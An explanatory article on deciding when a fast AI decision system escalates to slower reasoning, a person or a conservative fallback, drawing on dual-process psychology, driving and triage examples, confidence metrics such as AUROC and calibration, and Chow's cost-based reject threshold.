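# Using confidence and urgency to choose between a quick response and slower reasoning in high-risk decisions

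## The choice between a quick default and slower reasoning

Software that drives a car or sorts patients in an emergency department can often answer almost at once, and could often find a better answer by working longer. Whether it should take longer depends on how likely the quick answer is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and how soon a decision is needed. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2022) gives the examples of an object that appears suddenly in front of a car and an object further up the road that is slowing traffic. A mistake about either object could hurt somebody, but the car only has time to work out what the second one is.

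### Three routes

A system making a high-risk decision can act on its *fast default*, the answer it can give almost at once, without step-by-step reasoning. It can also hold that answer back and start *slow reasoning*, which takes longer but may improve the answer by using more computation, a stronger model or explicit step-by-step thought. If the fast answer is doubtful and there is no time to reason, it can take a *fallback*, a cautious action its designers chose in advance, such as braking in the case of a car. *Escalation* means withholding the fast default and passing the decision to slow reasoning or to a person.

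The choice between a quick default and slower reasoning depends on confidence, stakes and available time. *Confidence* is the system's own score for how likely its fast answer is to be right. The score is useful only if it is related to actual correctness, which can be checked in two ways. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of right answers, so 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right. *Sensitivity* is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure, AUROC, runs from 0.5 for a score no better than chance to 1 for perfect separation. A system can have either property without the other. For example, a classifier that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for identifying mistakes.

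The *threshold* is the confidence below which the system escalates. *Time available* is the time left before the system must act or start its fallback. The definition includes the fallback because the fallback also takes time. For example, a car that keeps reasoning until the moment of impact has no time left to brake.

| Situation | Route | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, ordinary stakes | Act on the fast default | A cyclist in clear daylight; the car leaves room |
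| Unsure, with time | Reason, then act | An unclear object is slowing traffic well ahead |
| Unsure, without time | Take the fallback | An unclear object appears suddenly; the car brakes |
| Confident, very high stakes, time to check | Reason anyway, then act | A drug order looks right, a mistake could kill, and the patient is stable |

The drug order shows why confidence alone is a poor guide when errors are very harmful. A 2% chance of being wrong is acceptable when recommending a song, but not when the mistake could be a lethal dose, so higher stakes should raise the confidence required for a quick response. Stakes also vary within one task. Salay and Czarnecki point out that mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist may make no difference to a self-driving car's behaviour while the person is still far away.

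The clear-daylight row hides the hardest error to catch, the *missed escalation*. This is a wrong fast answer that the system gave with high confidence and that slow reasoning would have corrected. The system doesn't flag the error because it relies on a low confidence score to signal a problem.

### The psychological model behind the design

The design comes from dual-process theories in psychology, which divide human thinking into Type 1 processes, which run automatically once triggered, and Type 2 processes, which need working memory, the limited store in which a person holds information while using it. Type 1 is usually fast and Type 2 usually slow, although Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, do not define them by speed. In their *default-interventionist* account, Type 1 processing produces an intuitive answer by default, and Type 2 reasoning may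 intervene and replace it. Because working memory is limited, they expect intervention only when "difficulty, novelty, and motivation combine". Low confidence in the first answer makes intervention more likely, but people who feel sure rethink less even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

Rival theories hold that both types of thinking run in parallel from the start and that any conflict is settled afterwards. Evans and Stanovich object that the fast process would then have to wait for the slow one. They also object that working memory is too valuable to keep occupied. This second objection matters less for a machine, which can run two programs at once, though the extra computing costs money. But the delay matters just as much for a machine as for a person. A car that held every steering decision until its slow reasoner had finished would gain nothing from having a fast classifier.

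Some evidence counts against the default-interventionist account as a description of how people reason. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, reviews experiments in which people answer a problem twice, first immediately, usually under a deadline or while holding something else in memory, and then with as much time as they like. Most people who end up right were right the first time, whereas most should have started out wrong if slow thought corrects fast mistakes. He also cites an analysis by Lawson, Larrick and Soll of classic reasoning problems, where constraints on people's ability to deliberate cut average accuracy only from 62% to 52%. *Metareasoning*, an overview of research on how people monitor their own thinking, describes similar results for a well-known test of reflection, including a study that found only a weak correlation between how long people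 took and whether they were right.

De Neys also objects on logical grounds to the idea that a conflict between the fast and slow answers triggers slow reasoning. Detecting the conflict requires a slow answer, so slow reasoning must already have started, and the conflict can't explain why it did. The trigger must take little effort to compute and be available before any slow reasoning begins.

Engineers can avoid this problem more easily than psychologists because they choose the trigger. They can use a confidence score from the fast process, which doesn't require knowing the slow answer. The experiments raise a more practical concern, which is that escalation adds little if the fast process already gets right most of what the slow one would. Designers therefore have to measure the gain on their own system instead of assuming it from the analogy with people.

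### From fast classifier to conservative action

Salay and Czarnecki apply the default-interventionist pattern to one narrow task, deciding whether an image shows a member of a class such as "cyclist".

1. A first stage removes the effects of viewing conditions such as lighting, position and partial cover, so that later stages work from a standard representation of the object.
2. A neural network classifies the object from its visual features and gives a probability for each class it knows.
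3. A "good enough" test examines the result. If one class has a high probability and the others are low, the system accepts the answer. A nearly even spread suggests an unusual object, and two or three classes with similar probabilities suggest an ambiguous one.
4. If the result fails the test and time remains, a reasoning process proposes other classes and puts yes-or-no questions to the image, such as whether the thing has wheels. Fast classifiers answer these questions, and where one of their answers is also doubtful, the reasoner can intervene on that question in turn. More time allows more hypotheses and more evidence for each.
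5. If the result fails the test and there is no time, the uncertainty goes to the driving policy, the component that chooses the car's movements, which should then take a conservative action. A car that cannot tell whether the object is a pedestrian or a cyclist might treat it as a pedestrian, since that calls for more careful driving. A more formal version passes on a set of plausible classes in place of a single guess.

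Salay and Czarnecki argue that a reasoning step can add information the network lacks, because appearance does not define a class like "cyclist". A cyclist is someone who rides a thing with wheels and propels it by their own effort, and recumbent cycles look little like ordinary bicycles. Flowers tied to a bicycle frame might confuse a fast cyclist classifier, but a reasoner could use a flower classifier to identify them and conclude that they don't affect whether the rider is a cyclist. A single network would need to learn about every object that might ever appear alongside a cyclist. The reasoner instead draws on wider knowledge for rare cases and leaves typical ones to the fast classifier.

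Salay and Czarnecki's proposal is plausible, but they ran no experiments to test it. They assume that the network's probabilities are calibrated and require the slow answer never to be worse than the fast one, which somebody would have to verify. They also concede that the "good enough" test can detect only confusion between classes on its list. One of their example images resembles a cyclist but isn't one, and the test would catch it only if the network had a separate class for bicycle rides. They see detecting wholly unfamiliar objects at the fast stage as a key limitation. This gap is serious because the car can rely only on the fast stage when something unfamiliar appears suddenly.

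*Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* describes a related design, SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), and reports experiments on it. A fast solver always runs first, and a separate supervising component decides whether to call a slow one. The supervisor evaluates the proposed solution, the fast solver's confidence and its past record. If the solution is good enough, the supervisor accepts it. Otherwise, it can call the slow solver when the task demands a fully correct solution or when the expected improvement justifies the extra resources. The more recent *System Switch* (2026) applies the same idea, running a reasoning model only when a fast decision model has low confidence.

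A simulated agent had to cross ten grids without breaking hidden rules, with 500 runs per grid. SOFAI's average penalty was 156, compared with 622 for the fast solver alone and 208 for the slow one. It took less than half the slow solver's time. The results varied widely from run to run, with standard deviations larger than the averages, so the ranking is more informative than the exact figures.

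SOFAI's planning experiments show when such an arrangement helps. The fast solver was a language model trained to write plans, and every solver had 60 seconds per problem. With a slow planner that often ran out of time, the combination solved 84% of problems, compared with 71% for the language model alone and 76% for the planner alone. A different slow planner solved every problem by itself in an average of 0.66 seconds, while the language model took 2.21 seconds. Adding the language model to this planner produced shorter plans more often, but it didn't save time or solve more problems. Switching between a fast and a slow solver therefore makes sense only when the slow one takes longer or is more expensive to run.

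When time has run out and the fast solution is doubtful, SOFAI generally adopts it anyway, although its planning version can require a minimum level of correctness. Salay and Czarnecki call for a conservative action instead. A doubtful answer to a grid puzzle is better than none, but a doubtful answer on the road can kill someone, so the conservative action is the better rule for driving whenever one exists.

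### Caution under time pressure

Salay and Czarnecki warn that research does not clearly show that people in a hurry play safe, so this caution may not come naturally with the human model. The studies they found concern gambling, and some report more risk-taking under time pressure. They cite Madan, Spetch and Ludvig (2015), whose participants learned the outcomes of gambles by experience and chose the risky options more often when they had less time. Salay and Czarnecki say it is unclear whether results about money carry over to split-second decisions about safety.

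Other gambling studies found conflicting results. In *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description*, Wegier and Spaniol (2015) found that time pressure had no effect when people learned from experience, but made them less willing to take risks over losses when they read descriptions of the gambles. A review, *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, reports that most studies find more risk-seeking over gains under time pressure. It also covers a blackjack experiment in which time pressure made players more conservative at low levels of risk and bolder at high ones, a pattern that would be especially bad for a safety system to copy.

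The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis, *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2024), which statistically combined 213 effects from 83 papers and more than 65,000 people. Time pressure increased risk-taking in 38.5% of the effects and reduced it in 61.5%. People took fewer risks when the outcome was framed as a loss, which might favour caution on the road. These results are somewhat more encouraging than the evidence in 2022, though a count of effects does not show how large they are. Time pressure does not reliably make people cautious, so designers who want a system to be cautious when hurried will have to build that in.

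### High risk is not urgency

The two driving cases carry similar risk but differ in urgency. Medicine offers clearer examples, because emergency departments have to rank patients and can use the wrong measure to do it. *Development and validation of a score to identify in the Emergency Department* defines severity as the risk of a poor outcome and urgency as the potential to benefit from timely care. An hour's wait may change little for a severely ill patient with metastatic cancer, but a patient with facial angioedema, a rapid swelling that can block the airway, needs help immediately. *Validity of the Paediatric Canadian Triage Acuity Scale in a Tertiary Hospital* gives the example of a child with a dislocated shoulder, who needs urgent care but will rarely need a hospital bed. That study lists as a limitation that it used markers of severity to judge a scale meant to measure urgency.

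A decision system needs a definition that also takes account of how fast it can think. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) relates urgency to two quantities, the time available and the time required, and notes that a time limit does not by itself create pressure. A one-minute limit is no constraint on a reasoner that finishes in five seconds. Write *T*ₐ for the time available and *T*ᵣ for the time that slow reasoning needs. Let *G* be the expected gain from the reasoning and *c* the *cost of delay*, the value lost for each unit of time in which no action is taken. An *urgent decision* is then one in which

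*T*ᵣ > *T*ₐ  or  *c* × *T*ᵣ > *G*.

A quick default is better when slower reasoning would finish too late, or when the delay would do more harm than the reasoning would do good. The *expected value of computation* applies the same comparison to a little more reasoning. It is the expected gain from continuing briefly, minus the loss from the delay.

Urgency in this sense depends on both the situation and the reasoner, so a decision that is urgent for a slow reasoner can leave a faster one time to spare. High stakes don't by themselves make a decision urgent. They often increase *G*, because avoiding a worse mistake is worth more, and this is a reason to think longer when delay does little harm. A system that treated every high-risk decision as urgent would rush the cancer patient's treatment plan, where careful thought helps most. One that assumed low-risk decisions could always wait would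 leave the child with the dislocated shoulder in pain.

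## What the confidence signal must do and how to measure it

A set of ten decisions shows why escalation depends on the sensitivity of the confidence score and not on accuracy or calibration.

### Ten decisions

Suppose three systems each make ten decisions and may send three of them to a slow reasoner, which we assume is always right. Each system escalates the three answers with the lowest confidence and breaks ties at random.

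- System A gets eight right and reports 80% confidence every time.
- System B gets seven right. It reports 99% confidence for each of those and 95% for each of its three mistakes.
- System C also gets seven right, with confidences of 60, 70, 80, 85, 90, 92 and 96%. Its three mistakes have confidences of 30, 40 and 95%.

| System | Right at first | Average confidence | AUROC | Right after three escalations |
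|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 80% | 0.5 | 8.6 on average |
| B | 7 | 98% | 1 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 74% | 0.71 | 9 |

System A starts with the highest accuracy and perfect calibration but ends with the lowest accuracy after escalation, because it gives every answer the same confidence score. Its three escalations are therefore random and catch only 0.6 mistakes on average. System B is badly overconfident, but it scores all its mistakes below its correct answers, so escalation catches every one. System C gives a mistake 95% confidence, so that mistake is not escalated.

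AUROC is simple enough to calculate by hand. It is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. System C has seven right answers and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. All seven right answers have higher confidence than the mistakes at 30% and 40%, which accounts for 14 pairs. Only the right answer at 96% has higher confidence than the mistake at 95%, which adds one more. The AUROC is therefore 15/21, or 0.71.

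The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To calculate it, we sort answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. An ECE of 0.2 means confidence and accuracy differ by 20 percentage points on average. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that trivial predictors can minimise ECE, and System A is one of them.

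AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. With enough labelled examples, System B's designers could fix its calibration by rescaling its scores without changing their order. Rescaling can't help System A because its scores have no order to preserve. Calibration still matters when designers set a threshold, since a threshold of 90% would escalate none of System B's answers.

System B is an extreme case, but real models show a milder version of the same pattern. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested open language models from three families (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4). The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, even though their calibration error was high.

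### Types of signal and what they cost in time

The confidence signal that takes the least computation is the *top probability*, because a classifier produces it along with the answer. It is the highest of the probabilities the classifier gives to the possible answers.

*Token entropy* uses the same probabilities. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and a language model assigns a probability *p* to every token that could come next. Entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the model spreads the probability over more tokens. Calculating entropy takes almost no extra time.

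*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two such signals in a reward model, which judges which of two AI answers people would prefer. In its fast mode, the model produces a single token, A or B. One signal is the gap between the probabilities of A and B, and the other is how much probability the model gives to irrelevant tokens. The smaller version of the model took 47 milliseconds for a fast judgement and 21 seconds for written reasoning, while the larger one took 117 milliseconds and 27 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels less than 2 metres in 117 milliseconds and about 375 metres in 27 seconds.

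Combining the two signals added little. On one benchmark, the larger model scored 87.9% with both, 87.2% with the gap alone and 86.7% with the leakage measure alone. On another, the gap alone scored slightly higher than the combination and saved far more computation. The combined rule saved less computation than either signal alone, as would be expected if one low signal were enough to start slow reasoning. But the paper states that slow reasoning starts only when both signals are low, which should mean fewer slow runs than with either alone. Anyone copying the rule should check which version the code uses.

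A third signal is *agreement between repeated samples*. The system answers the same question several times with some randomness, and the share of matching answers becomes the confidence score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a guide for practitioners, gives typical times of 10–70 milliseconds for a specialised fast model and 0.5–5 seconds for a language model. Five language-model samples would therefore take 2.5–25 seconds one after another. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but still needs five times the computation of a single answer.

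A language model can also give a *stated confidence*, a number it writes when a prompt asks how sure it is. Writing the number takes extra time, and how it compares with token probability depends heavily on the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compared the two signals in 20 settings. The AUROC gap between them averaged 0.145 when the researchers read the token probability of the answer alone. Changing the text around the answer moved that gap by 0.189 on average, and in 8 of the 20 settings it clearly reversed which signal had the better AUROC. A test is therefore informative only if it uses the same prompt as the finished system.

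A model can state its confidence before or after reasoning, and *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to do both. Only the confidence stated beforehand can help decide whether to reason at all.

*Novelty detectors* measure how far an input differs from the training data. A simple one compares the network's internal representation of an image with those of training images. This can help with wholly unfamiliar objects, which Salay and Czarnecki's driving design can't detect at the fast stage. But novelty is not the same as error. A bicycle in an unusual colour is novel but easy to recognise, while a familiar shape in fog may be impossible to identify. A novelty detector therefore works better alongside a confidence score than in place of one.

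A related option is a *probe*, a small classifier that developers train to predict from a network's internal activity whether its answer is right. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) tested such methods on language models' verdicts about code. Methods that read the internal activity reached AUROCs of 0.69–0.83. The models' ordinary confidence reached 0.64–0.67 for one model and 0.54–0.57, close to chance, for the other. Probes run quickly, but training one requires answers labelled right or wrong.

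| Signal | What it requires | Added time | Suitable for urgent decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | The fast answer's own probabilities | Almost none | Yes |
| Token entropy | The same probabilities | Almost none | Yes |
| Probe | A small trained classifier | Small | Yes, after a timing test |
| Novelty detector | A comparison with training inputs | Small for simple versions | Yes, after a timing test |
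| Stated confidence | A prompt and some extra tokens | Often a noticeable part of a second or more | Only with a generous deadline |
| Agreement between samples | Several complete answers | At least one more answer, often several | Rarely |

### The System Switch experiments

In *System Switch*, Gianluca Bailo used real models and the shooting game Doom to test how much sensitivity matters. Every half second, a fast model reads a text description of the player's health, nearby enemies, items and doors, and picks a command such as attacking an enemy, collecting an item or opening a door. The test used 600 of these choices from games that Bailo had kept out of any training data. An answer counted as right if it matched a rule-based player's choice.

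Nine fast models answered the questions without any training on the game. Five of them had similar accuracy, but their confidence scores differed widely in quality. The last column shows how much accuracy each gained when its least confident 30% of decisions went to a reasoning model, compared with sending a random 30%.

| Fast model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | AUROC with shuffled options | Gain over random escalation |
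|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.72 | +0.15 |
| Laya, typed-decisions | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.69 | +0.05 |
| Clef-Flash 9B | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.68 | Not reported |
| Kev 9B | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.70 | −0.01 |
| Strands Decider 2B | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.52 | −0.02 |

Escalating 30% of the base Laya model's decisions to the reasoning model, Qwen3.6, raised accuracy from 0.56 to 0.75. Qwen3.6 scored 0.69 by itself. Random escalation would have reached about 0.60, and a perfect selector that escalated only real mistakes would have reached 0.76. Kev 9B and Strands Decider were the two most accurate fast models, but choosing their escalations by confidence was no better than choosing at random. Clef-Flash had the best calibration of the five but only middling sensitivity.

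About half of the base Laya model's gain depended on Qwen3.6 reasoning in text before it answered. With reasoning switched off, the gain over random escalation fell from 0.15 to 0.07, because Qwen3.6 then collected items too often, as the fast models did. Gemma 4, a weaker reasoner, scored only 0.50 alone and hit its token limit on a third of the questions, but it still raised the base Laya model's score to 0.67. A reasoner that is less accurate overall can help if it does well on the questions where the fast model has low confidence.

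The rise to 0.75 is somewhat inflated, because Bailo picked the best fast model and the 30% escalation rate on the same questions that measured the gain. A fairer test split the games in half 500 times, choosing the model and the rate on one half and measuring the result on the other. The gain over random escalation was 0.13 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.18), and the combination's advantage over the better of its two models was 0.05 (interval −0.12 to 0.11). The experiment is therefore good evidence that confidence can be used to choose what to escalate, but little evidence that the combination beats the reasoner alone. The combination is still useful in practice because it roughly matches the reasoner's accuracy while calling the reasoner much less often.

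The order of the options also inflated the results. The game software always lists the commands in the same order, and the first option was correct in 41% of the questions. Strands Decider chose the first option 65% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.38 when Bailo shuffled the list. Shuffling lowered the base Laya model's AUROC from 0.89 to 0.72, so part of its apparent sensitivity came from the order of the list. With the model and rate again chosen on separate games, the gain over random escalation shrank to 0.08, and the combination scored slightly below the reasoner alone. The link between sensitivity and gain held up better, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between AUROC and gain across the nine models in both orders.

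The base Laya model's confidence mostly tracked the type of situation. It was high for fights, where the model was right 98% of the time, and low for moments when the player should head for the exit, where it was never right. Among questions with the same type of correct command, its AUROC was 0.52, about chance. The differences between types were enough for useful escalation in a test with a balanced mix of situations, but confidence would have been almost no help in a stretch of play where every decision was of one type. A designer should therefore measure AUROC within the important types of case as well as overall. A medical system might be more confident about rashes than fevers because it diagnoses rashes more accurately, yet be just as confident in its wrong fever diagnoses as in its correct ones.

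A small test can also lead to choosing the wrong model. In a pilot with 130 questions, the typed-decisions version of Laya had a higher AUROC than the base version, but in the larger test the base version's was higher. Even with 600 questions, the 95% interval for Strands Decider ran from 0.47 to 0.71. The intervals come from resampling whole games, because moments from the same game are similar and provide less information than independent examples.

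In all of these experiments, the reasoner had as much time as it needed. Bailo also ran 33 live games of three minutes each, with play continuing while the reasoner ran. The fast model took a median of 29 milliseconds per decision. Slow reasoning started when the fast model's confidence stayed low for three decisions in a row or when the player stopped making progress. Some versions used only one of these triggers. The reasoner then used the current frame to choose a plan that overrode the fast model's commands.

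No game reached the exit. In the versions that let a plan run until it succeeded, failed or hit a time limit, each plan was typically based on a frame 9–29 seconds old by the time it took effect. Many plans also failed at closed doors. Bailo had told the reasoner that some doors need keys, but the text description didn't distinguish locked doors from ordinary ones, and the reasoner often mistook ordinary doors for locked ones.

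For comparison, Bailo kept the same triggers but replaced the reasoner with a fixed rule that always ordered the player to explore. The rule covered as much of the map as the best reasoning version and opened slightly more doors (9.7 per game versus 8.0), but it led to about twice as many deaths (2.7 per game versus 1.3). With only three games per version, the difference in deaths could be chance, although the rule also led to more deaths with the other fast model. The base Laya model stood still throughout every game when it played alone, and either the reasoner or the rule got it moving. The live games therefore support using low confidence to interrupt a failing fast process, but they give much weaker support for spending the time after the interruption on reasoning.

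### Confident errors

Even a sensitive score leaves some mistakes at the top of the ranking. Wu and colleagues tested the reward model on 14,632 comparisons from three benchmarks. In 1,523 of these, the fast judgement was wrong and slow reasoning would have been right. The system escalated 1,459 of those cases (95.8%) and missed 64.

That rate is less impressive because the system sent 61% of all comparisons to slow reasoning. Random escalation at the same rate would have caught about 931 of the fixable errors and missed about 592. Using confidence to choose which comparisons to escalate cut the misses to about a ninth of that. On the hardest benchmark, the system missed no fixable errors, but it accepted only 59 of 700 fast answers, so it had few chances to miss one.

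The paper reports 1,523 fixable errors, but a separate breakdown by benchmark gives 1,803. If the count of 64 misses is correct, the larger total would put the share caught at 96.5%, so the discrepancy barely affects the conclusion.

Of the 5,687 fast answers the system accepted, 214 (3.8%) were wrong, compared with about 17.5% of fast answers across all comparisons. Slow reasoning would have corrected only 64 of the 214 errors and left the other 150 wrong. Escalation can also do harm. In the breakdown by benchmark, the fast judgement was right and the slow one wrong in 860 cases.

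Missed escalations made up 0.44% of all comparisons. For a system that ranks chatbot answers, this is a small loss. At the same rate, a system that approved 10,000 drug orders a day would let through 44 avoidable mistakes a day, all with high confidence. A stricter threshold would catch more of them but require more slow reasoning, and it can't catch mistakes made with as much confidence as the best answers. Finding those requires something other than the confidence score, such as checking a random sample of confident answers or always using slow reasoning for the most dangerous decisions.

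### Unfamiliar inputs

Developers usually measure confidence on data similar to the training data. A deployed system may face different hospitals, weather or users, and tests from 2026 give conflicting evidence about how reliable its confidence remains under such changes.

*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) reports the largest loss, in a test of models that pick out names in financial text. One model was an encoder, a network that labels a whole text at once. Its top probability predicted its errors very well on familiar text, with an AUROC of 0.922, but this fell to 0.633 on news and 0.615 on tweets. A small text-generating model, scored using only the probabilities of the words in the name, started lower at 0.801 but fell only to 0.690 and 0.721, so its signal was more reliable than the encoder's on the unfamiliar text. A system making urgent decisions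 would be likely to use a signal like the encoder's top probability because it takes little compute.

Agreement between samples was much better calibrated in that test, with an ECE of 0.10–0.12 compared with 0.36–0.41 for the name-based score. However, the pattern reversed in the highest-confidence group on both kinds of unfamiliar text. The model could give the same wrong answer repeatedly, so drawing more samples would not have exposed the error.

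*CorrectGuard* (2026) got a different result using separate models to estimate whether a security filter had made the right decision. On 13 datasets left out of training, even the best-calibrated combination had an ECE of 0.206, though AUROC stayed high for all the estimators. The confidence values were unreliable, but doubtful decisions still ranked near the bottom. Escalating a fixed share of cases with the lowest confidence would therefore have worked better than escalating every case below a fixed confidence value.

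Probes can lose sensitivity too. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, changing the programming language lowered a probe's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.67 for one model. A method that used only the parts of the model's internal activity that causally affect its verdict fell less, to 0.73, while ordinary confidence scored 0.64. For the other model, every trained method lost between 0.07 and 0.12, and the causal method did not reduce the loss. The results for stated confidence in *CALIBER* are more encouraging. Training models on mathematics problems improved their calibration, and the improvement carried over to science and general-knowledge questions.

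These tests cover language tasks, not driving or medicine, but they still give designers good reason to measure AUROC separately on the unfamiliar conditions they expect, such as night driving or a new hospital's scans. The signal that works best on familiar data may not be the best elsewhere. Small changes matter too. *Calibration Is Not Enough* points out that the standard measures of calibration and sensitivity don't test whether confidence stays stable when somebody rewords a question. Attackers who distort confidence are a separate problem.

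### How people's confidence compares

People also use a quick signal to decide whether to think again. Psychologists call it the *feeling of rightness*, meaning how right the first answer that comes to mind feels. They study it with the two-answer experiments described earlier, but also ask people to rate how right their quick answer feels before reconsidering it. *Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017) reviews the results, which show that people rarely change an answer that feels right and change it more often when the feeling is weak.

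The feeling can mislead because answers that come to mind quickly feel right whether or not they are. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. When a wrong answer comes this easily, a person can fail to switch to slower reasoning, which is the human equivalent of a missed escalation.

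In *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023) varied how long it took people to enter an answer after thinking of it, and found no effect on the feeling of rightness or on further reflection. The feeling seems to depend on how quickly the answer comes to mind. Like the probability a machine assigns to its top answer, it arrives with the first answer and takes almost no extra work.

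People also lower their standards the longer they work on a question. Ackerman and Thompson describe experiments in which people at first gave only answers they felt confident about, but later accepted some with confidence as low as 20%, even when they could say "I don't know". A machine that copied this behaviour would be least confident in the answers it took longest to reach, and would still act on them.

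Confidence in driving follows some of the same patterns. Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024), in *Are you sure?*, asked 17 people in a simulator to decide whether to turn left in front of an oncoming car. When the gap was larger, drivers who turned were more confident and drivers who waited were less confident. Drivers were also less confident in slower decisions. The ratings varied sensibly with the evidence, but the study didn't check whether they matched the safety of each decision. Drivers also gave the ratings after completing the turn, too late to prompt further thought.

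Evidence from medicine is less reassuring. In one experiment, 118 general internists in the United States each diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and only 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 out of 10 to 6.4. More confident physicians asked for fewer additional tests. Physicians did ask for more reference material on the harder cases, so they responded to the difficulty even though their confidence ratings barely changed. Four written cases can't establish how often physicians err in practice, but a hospital that sought second opinions only on low-confidence diagnoses would probably have missed many of these mistakes.

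## Setting the threshold when there is time to think

A hospital that wants second opinions on doubtful diagnoses has to decide how much doubt is enough to ask for one. If the patient is stable and waiting does no harm, the threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be, how much time and money the second opinion takes, and how much more likely it is to be right.

### Comparing the expected losses

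Let *p* be the probability that the fast answer is right, and *q* the probability that slow reasoning would get the same case right. An error causes a loss *L*, and escalating to slow reasoning causes a loss *c*, measured in the same units. When there is plenty of time, *c* is mostly the computing or staff time used.

Acting on the fast answer has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. Escalating has an expected loss of *c* + (1 − *q*)*L*, because the system pays for the reasoning and may still be wrong. Escalation is better when the second amount is smaller, which simplifies to

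(*q* − *p*)*L* > *c*.

If slow reasoning is always right, *q* is 1 and the system should escalate whenever *p* is below 1 − *c*/*L*. With *c* = 2, this threshold is 0.80 for *L* = 10 and 0.98 for *L* = 100, so the system should accept an answer with 90% confidence in the first case but escalate in the second. If an error is no worse than an escalation (*L* ≤ *c*), the system should never escalate.

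The rule comes from early work on machines that read printed text. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, worked out when such a machine should reject a badly printed character instead of identifying it. He gave a weight to each type of error, rejection and correct reading, and minimised the expected loss. Highleyman (1962) credits him with the general solution and describes a simple case where every error carries the same loss *L*, every rejection carries a smaller loss *c*, and correct answers carry none, which gives the threshold 1 − *c*/*L*. Later work such as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the cost-based model to a paper Chow published in 1970, but the 1957 paper already weighs errors against rejections.

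A fixed rejection cost leaves out the chance that the slow reasoner also makes a mistake. If the slow reasoner is right with probability *q*, the full cost of passing a case on is *c* + (1 − *q*)*L*, which rises with the stakes, and the threshold becomes *q* − *c*/*L*. When *q* is 0.95, the two thresholds above fall to 0.75 and 0.93. Raising the stakes further can't push the threshold above 0.95, because a fast answer with confidence above that level is more likely to be right than the slow one.

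High thresholds are also very sensitive to poor calibration. Suppose a system overstates its confidence by five percentage points, and slow reasoning is always right but carries a loss of 2. If a wrong answer carries a loss of *L* = 10, an answer with a stated confidence of 80% is right 75% of the time, so acting on it gives an average loss of 2.5, slightly more than slow reasoning. At *L* = 100, an answer with a stated confidence of 98% is right 93% of the time, and the average loss from acting on it is 7. Designers have little data for checking such high confidence. Among 100 answers that are right 98% of the time, they would expect only two errors, too few to tell 98% from 96%.

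*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. A medical classifier that is overconfident about one disease could then have a stricter threshold for that disease alone.

### When more thought adds little

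The rule depends on *q* as much as on *p*, so the least confident answers aren't always the ones to escalate. These invented cases all have an escalation cost of 2.

| Case | *p* | *q* | *L* | (*q* − *p*)*L* | Escalate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear scan with an unusual pattern | 0.70 | 0.95 | 10 | 2.5 | Yes |
| A badly blurred scan | 0.50 | 0.52 | 10 | 0.2 | No |
| A drug order that looks right | 0.95 | 0.99 | 100 | 4 | Yes |
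| A drug order with no allergy record | 0.60 | 0.60 | 100 | 0 | No |

The system is much more confident about the first drug order than about the blurred scan, but only the drug order is worth escalating. A confidence threshold alone would escalate the scan instead.

The gain may be small because the fast and slow processes share a bias. If developers trained both on records in which doctors had often missed a disease in women, both may miss it too, and the slow one may just produce a longer justification. Shared errors of some kind were common in the reward-model test by Wu and colleagues, where slow reasoning would not have corrected most of the mistakes the system accepted. A slow process that uses different training data or a different method is more likely to catch such mistakes than a longer run of the same model.

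Another reason is missing information. A model can reason for an hour about a drug order and still be unable to determine whether the patient is allergic to penicillin. Low confidence is appropriate here, but it doesn't show whether the difficulty comes from the reasoning or from missing facts.

Designers can estimate *q* by running both processes on a random sample of cases with known answers, grouping the cases by confidence and type, and comparing the processes' accuracy in each group. The sample should include confident answers, because without them designers could not detect missed escalations. The slow process's overall accuracy is a poor substitute for *q*, as results for the weaker reasoner in the *System Switch* experiments showed.

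### Asking, testing or declining

When reasoning can't supply the missing fact, the system can gather information, ask someone, or decline to decide, and it can compare the expected losses of these options in the same way. For the drug order with no allergy record, acting at once has an expected loss of 40, and reasoning first raises this to 42. If asking the patient adds a loss of 5 but raises the chance of a correct order to 98%, the expected loss is 5 + 2 = 7. If the patient is unconscious and no record exists, the system might decline to approve the order and leave it to a clinician. Declining delays treatment, but if the loss from that is 20, declining is still better than guessing.

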